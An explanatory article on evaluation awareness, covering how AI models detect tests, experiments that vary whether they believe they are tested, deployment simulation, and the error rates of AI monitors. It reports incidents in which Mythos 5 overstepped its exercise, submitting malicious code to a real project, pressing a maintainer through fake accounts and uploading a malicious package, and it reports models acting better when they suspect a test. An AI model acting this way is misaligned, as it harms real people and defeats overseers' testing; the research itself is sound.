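The simplest way to check whether a model suspects a test is to ask it. But the question itself raises the possibility, so the answer indicates whether the model can tell a test from real use, not whether it would have considered this unprompted. For example, Claude Sonnet 4.5 and a preview of Claude Opus 4.5 could both distinguish tests from real use, but the Opus preview raised the possibility of a test unprompted less often. Answers also depend on how the tester asks. In September 2026, Anthropic reported questioning Claude Mythos 5 about a run in which it had attacked real systems during a security exercise. The model admitted possible harm more readily when told that no outside observer would see its answers.

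Researchers can also read the reasoning that a model writes before it acts. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Hobbhahn (2025), the head of the safety lab Apollo Research, put the rate of test awareness at 1–2% for Claude Sonnet 3.7 and 20.6% for some later experimental models. Rates have since risen much further in some tests. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI) reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) that a pre-release version of Claude Mythos 5.2 considered in 96% of cases that it might be in an alignment evaluation, which tests whether a model behaves as its developers intend.

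A model can consider the possibility that it is being tested without believing it, and can believe it without writing it down. Forkast reports that Apollo found voiced awareness of testing in 16% of samples from OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, down from 43% for a version of GPT-5.5. The newer model may suspect tests less often, or only mention its suspicions less often.

Researchers can look for signs in a model's internal activity that it suspects a test without saying so. For the Mythos 5.2 system card, which reports Anthropic's tests of the model, Anthropic had an investigator review transcripts of the model's behavior with access to readouts of its internal activity. A judge then scored each transcript from 1 to 10, where 6 or more means that the readouts connect awareness of a test to a concrete choice the model made. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*,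 reports that 43% of transcripts scored at least 6, compared with 36% for Opus 5.5, 35% for Mythos 5.1 and 32% for Opus 5.

This 43% measures something narrower than AISI's 96%, and the two figures come from different tests. The 43% is closer to what a tester needs because it concerns suspicion that affected a choice. But it relies on a judge's reading of each transcript rather than a comparison with what the model would have done without the suspicion. cheema mainly complains that the system card gives little or no estimate of how much awareness changes the model's behavior, or in which direction. In the formula, Anthropic has published evidence about q but hardly any about a − b.

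### Telling the model that it is in a test

Researchers can estimate a − b by keeping the task the same and changing whether the model has reason to believe it is being tested. Hobbhahn reported that models did more covert harm when researchers removed the models' awareness of being tested, and less when they added it. Ordinary test scores were therefore too favorable for those models.

*Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness* (peralice, November 2026) reports how often Claude Fable 5.2, the generally available version of Mythos 5.2, took a tempting shortcut in a task. The model took it in 34% of runs, but in only 7% when the prompt began by saying that the task was part of a benchmark measuring agent behavior. For the earlier Fable 5.1, the same line lowered the rate only from 57% to 53%.

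The effect on real use could be larger or smaller than those 27 points. Fable 5.2 may have suspected a test in some runs even without the added line, which would make 34% lower than its rate when it suspects nothing. But the line may also have worked partly as a hint to behave well. peralice calls the result very tentative because it came from a couple of days' work and the chart covers a single environment.

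A larger study found an error in the opposite direction. In *Eval-production behavior gaps in agent safety and the role of eval-awareness*, Hsu and Arnesen (2026) compared how six models behaved in OpenAI's safety tests and in real use. In both settings, the models were working as agents on long tasks when they came across an obstacle, such as a warning or restriction, and had to decide how to respond. All six did worse in the tests than in comparable real situations.

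Telling an agent only that it was being evaluated made no significant difference. Telling it what the evaluation measured changed its success rate substantially, and giving it a false purpose changed the rate in the opposite direction. The gap between tests and real use was largest for the models that most often misstated that purpose. An agent that treats a test as a measure of persistence, for instance, might continue despite a warning that it would heed in real use.

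The intervention is good evidence that the supposed purpose of a test affects scores. It is weaker evidence that this explains the whole gap, because the real situations were comparable but not identical to the tests, and some of the gap may come from differences in the tasks. The supposed purpose may also explain peralice's result, since the added line described the benchmark as measuring behavior, and Fable 5.2 therefore had information about the test's purpose as well as the fact that it was a test.

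### Replaying an attack on a real developer

In July 2026, UK AISI gave Claude Mythos 5 exercises that required it to retrieve protected data from a simulated network. AISI's *Incident Report* explains that the institute runs such tests under deliberately permissive conditions, with open internet access and some safety filters off. In 9 of 43 runs, the model took actions beyond the intended scope that affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). In the most serious case, it submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to press the maintainer to accept it. AISI found no resulting harm.

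The model's reasoning suggested that it had innocently mistaken the people for part of the exercise. *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour* (Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation in simulated replicas of the exercise. Mythos 5 again often concluded that its targets were simulated, and gave invalid reasons. It also often attacked in situations where, when asked directly, it answered that an attack would harm real people. UK AISI's *Investigating alignment failures in AISI’s incident* (2026) reports that telling the model the target was a real, unrelated person did not lower the rate of attack.

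If the belief in a simulation had been driving the attacks, contradicting it should have reduced them. The replicas really were simulations, though, so the model may not have believed what it was told. But Anthropic got a similar result from a real incident. In an earlier exercise, a configuration error left Mythos 5 connected to the internet, and the model uploaded a malicious package to the public repository that supplies most Python software.

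Anthropic restarted the model from points in that transcript after editing the evidence it saw about whether the environment was real. Stronger signs that it was real made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm, but didn't meaningfully change its actions until the evidence was unambiguous, at which point it stopped.

Claude Opus 4.7's behavior depended on whether it believed it had permission. It recognized that its target was a real company but assumed the exercise allowed the attack. When Anthropic added clues that nobody had authorized the attack, the attack rate dropped significantly. In its single original run, a third model stopped on its own after realizing that its target was real. It kept attacking in most reruns, so the original run had made it look more cautious than it was.

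Anthropic first described these events as closer to operational failures because the models kept writing that they were in a simulation. It later wrote that it should not have made such strong claims about what Claude believed based on Claude's statements alone. Järviniemi and colleagues argue that testers should treat misbehavior as important evidence of an alignment failure even if the model's reasoning says the situation is simulated. Otherwise they would excuse the July attack, in which the model concluded that real people were simulated. In the formula, q_use isn't zero, and a model's recklessness in supposed simulations can carry over into real use.

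### Why did the newer models attack less?

In Anthropic's replica of the Python incident, Mythos 5 was willing to take a severely harmful action about 80% of the time. The rate was about 30% for the newer Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, which took harmful actions only after correctly stating that the environment was simulated. In AISI's replays, newer Claude models also attacked less and said more often that they were in a test.

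XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026) describes a disagreement over why attack rates fell. Anthropic suggests that better training may have contributed, while AISI can't rule out that the models were cautious because they recognized the test. The lower rates fit both explanations, since training would lower a and b, and recognizing the test would raise q_test.

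Anthropic has some separate evidence for its view. Adding more alignment exercises to training reduced biased reasoning on a test that wasn't used in training. Biased reasoning here means interpreting evidence in whatever way justifies continuing. But a model might recognize this test too. Experiments that vary whether the model believes it is being tested, as peralice's did, would help more than more scores from tests like this one.

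### Tests made from real conversations

Discarding every run in which the model's output mentions suspicion of a test gives the correct rate of misbehavior only if every suspicion appears in the output. If it does, the example at the start would be left with 1,000 of its 10,000 cases and a rate of 2%, with a margin of about 0.9 points. If only half of the suspicions appear, 5,500 cases remain, only 1,000 of them free of suspicion, and the measured rate is 0.36%. The unsuspicious runs may also be unusual in other ways, for example because they contain the least tempting opportunities to misbehave. And when a model considers the possibility of a test in 96% of cases, only 40 of every 1,000 remain. Even if none of those 40 contained misbehavior, the true rate could be as high as 7%.

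Another approach, which OpenAI calls deployment simulation, is to build the test from real use. Engineers take recent conversations with an existing model, remove details that identify the users, and have the new model write the next reply. Graders then check the replies for unwanted behavior. The test cases look real because everything before the new reply comes from an actual conversation. OpenAI reports that this seems to reduce evaluation awareness significantly.

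The method also gave useful forecasts for GPT-5.4. Among kinds of misbehavior whose rate in real use changed by a factor of at least 1.5, it predicted the direction of the change correctly 92% of the time. A comparison set built from deliberately difficult prompts was right 54% of the time, about the same as guessing. Predicting the direction is easier than predicting the rate, and leaving out small changes makes it easier still. But the direction is often what a developer needs to know when deciding whether a new model is worse than the last one.

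The method can miss rare behavior. OpenAI notes that it covers only risks above a certain prevalence in current traffic. A tester would need about three million conversations to have a 95% chance of seeing at least one example of something that happens once in a million. Traditional tests can focus on rare behavior by creating the situations that provoke it, but those situations may look like tests.

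The conversations also come from the old model, so this is still an open-loop test, and a single reply doesn't show where the new model's own conversations would lead. Agents that use tools are even harder to test this way, because the tester has to recreate the files, accounts and websites as they were at that moment. A mistake in the reconstruction can make the outcome wrong, and may also reveal to the agent that it is being tested.

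### Watching the model after release

Monitoring a released model avoids the problem of realism because the cases are real. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment* (2026) lists monitoring during training and deployment alongside fixed tests, deployment simulation and adversarial audits. Researchers can also use production records to check the tests, as in Hsu and Arnesen's study, and OpenAI has begun to track the gap they found.

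The main drawback of measuring a model in real use is that any harm happens before anyone can measure it. Apollo Research points out that harm can start before public release, because companies use new models internally. Its *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that outsiders who test only the final version see too little, and proposes giving them the same access as employees.

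Nobody can read millions of transcripts, so companies use other AI models as monitors, and these make mistakes. Suppose a monitor catches 80% of misbehavior and wrongly flags 1% of ordinary cases. If a model misbehaves in 2% of cases, the monitor flags 2.58%. The company can recover the true rate from the share of cases flagged:

$$\text{true rate}=\frac{\text{share flagged}-\text{false-alarm rate}}{\text{catch rate}-\text{false-alarm rate}}$$

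Suppose the next model misbehaves half as often, and the monitor flags 1.79%. The lower rate reflects a real improvement. But if the next model misbehaved as often as the old one and the monitor caught only 40% of it, the monitor would flag 1.78%. To tell the two cases apart, people have to check a random sample that includes transcripts the monitor didn't flag, and repeat the check for each new model.

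The catch rate can differ greatly between incidents and between monitors. Anthropic ran several of its monitors on records of its three main incidents. Its new live monitors caught such behavior reliably. Monitors that reviewed the models' reasoning afterwards would have caught two of the incidents but missed the Python one, because they accepted Mythos 5's claim that the environment was simulated. AISI warns that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening, so a catch rate measured on one generation of models may overstate the rate for the next.
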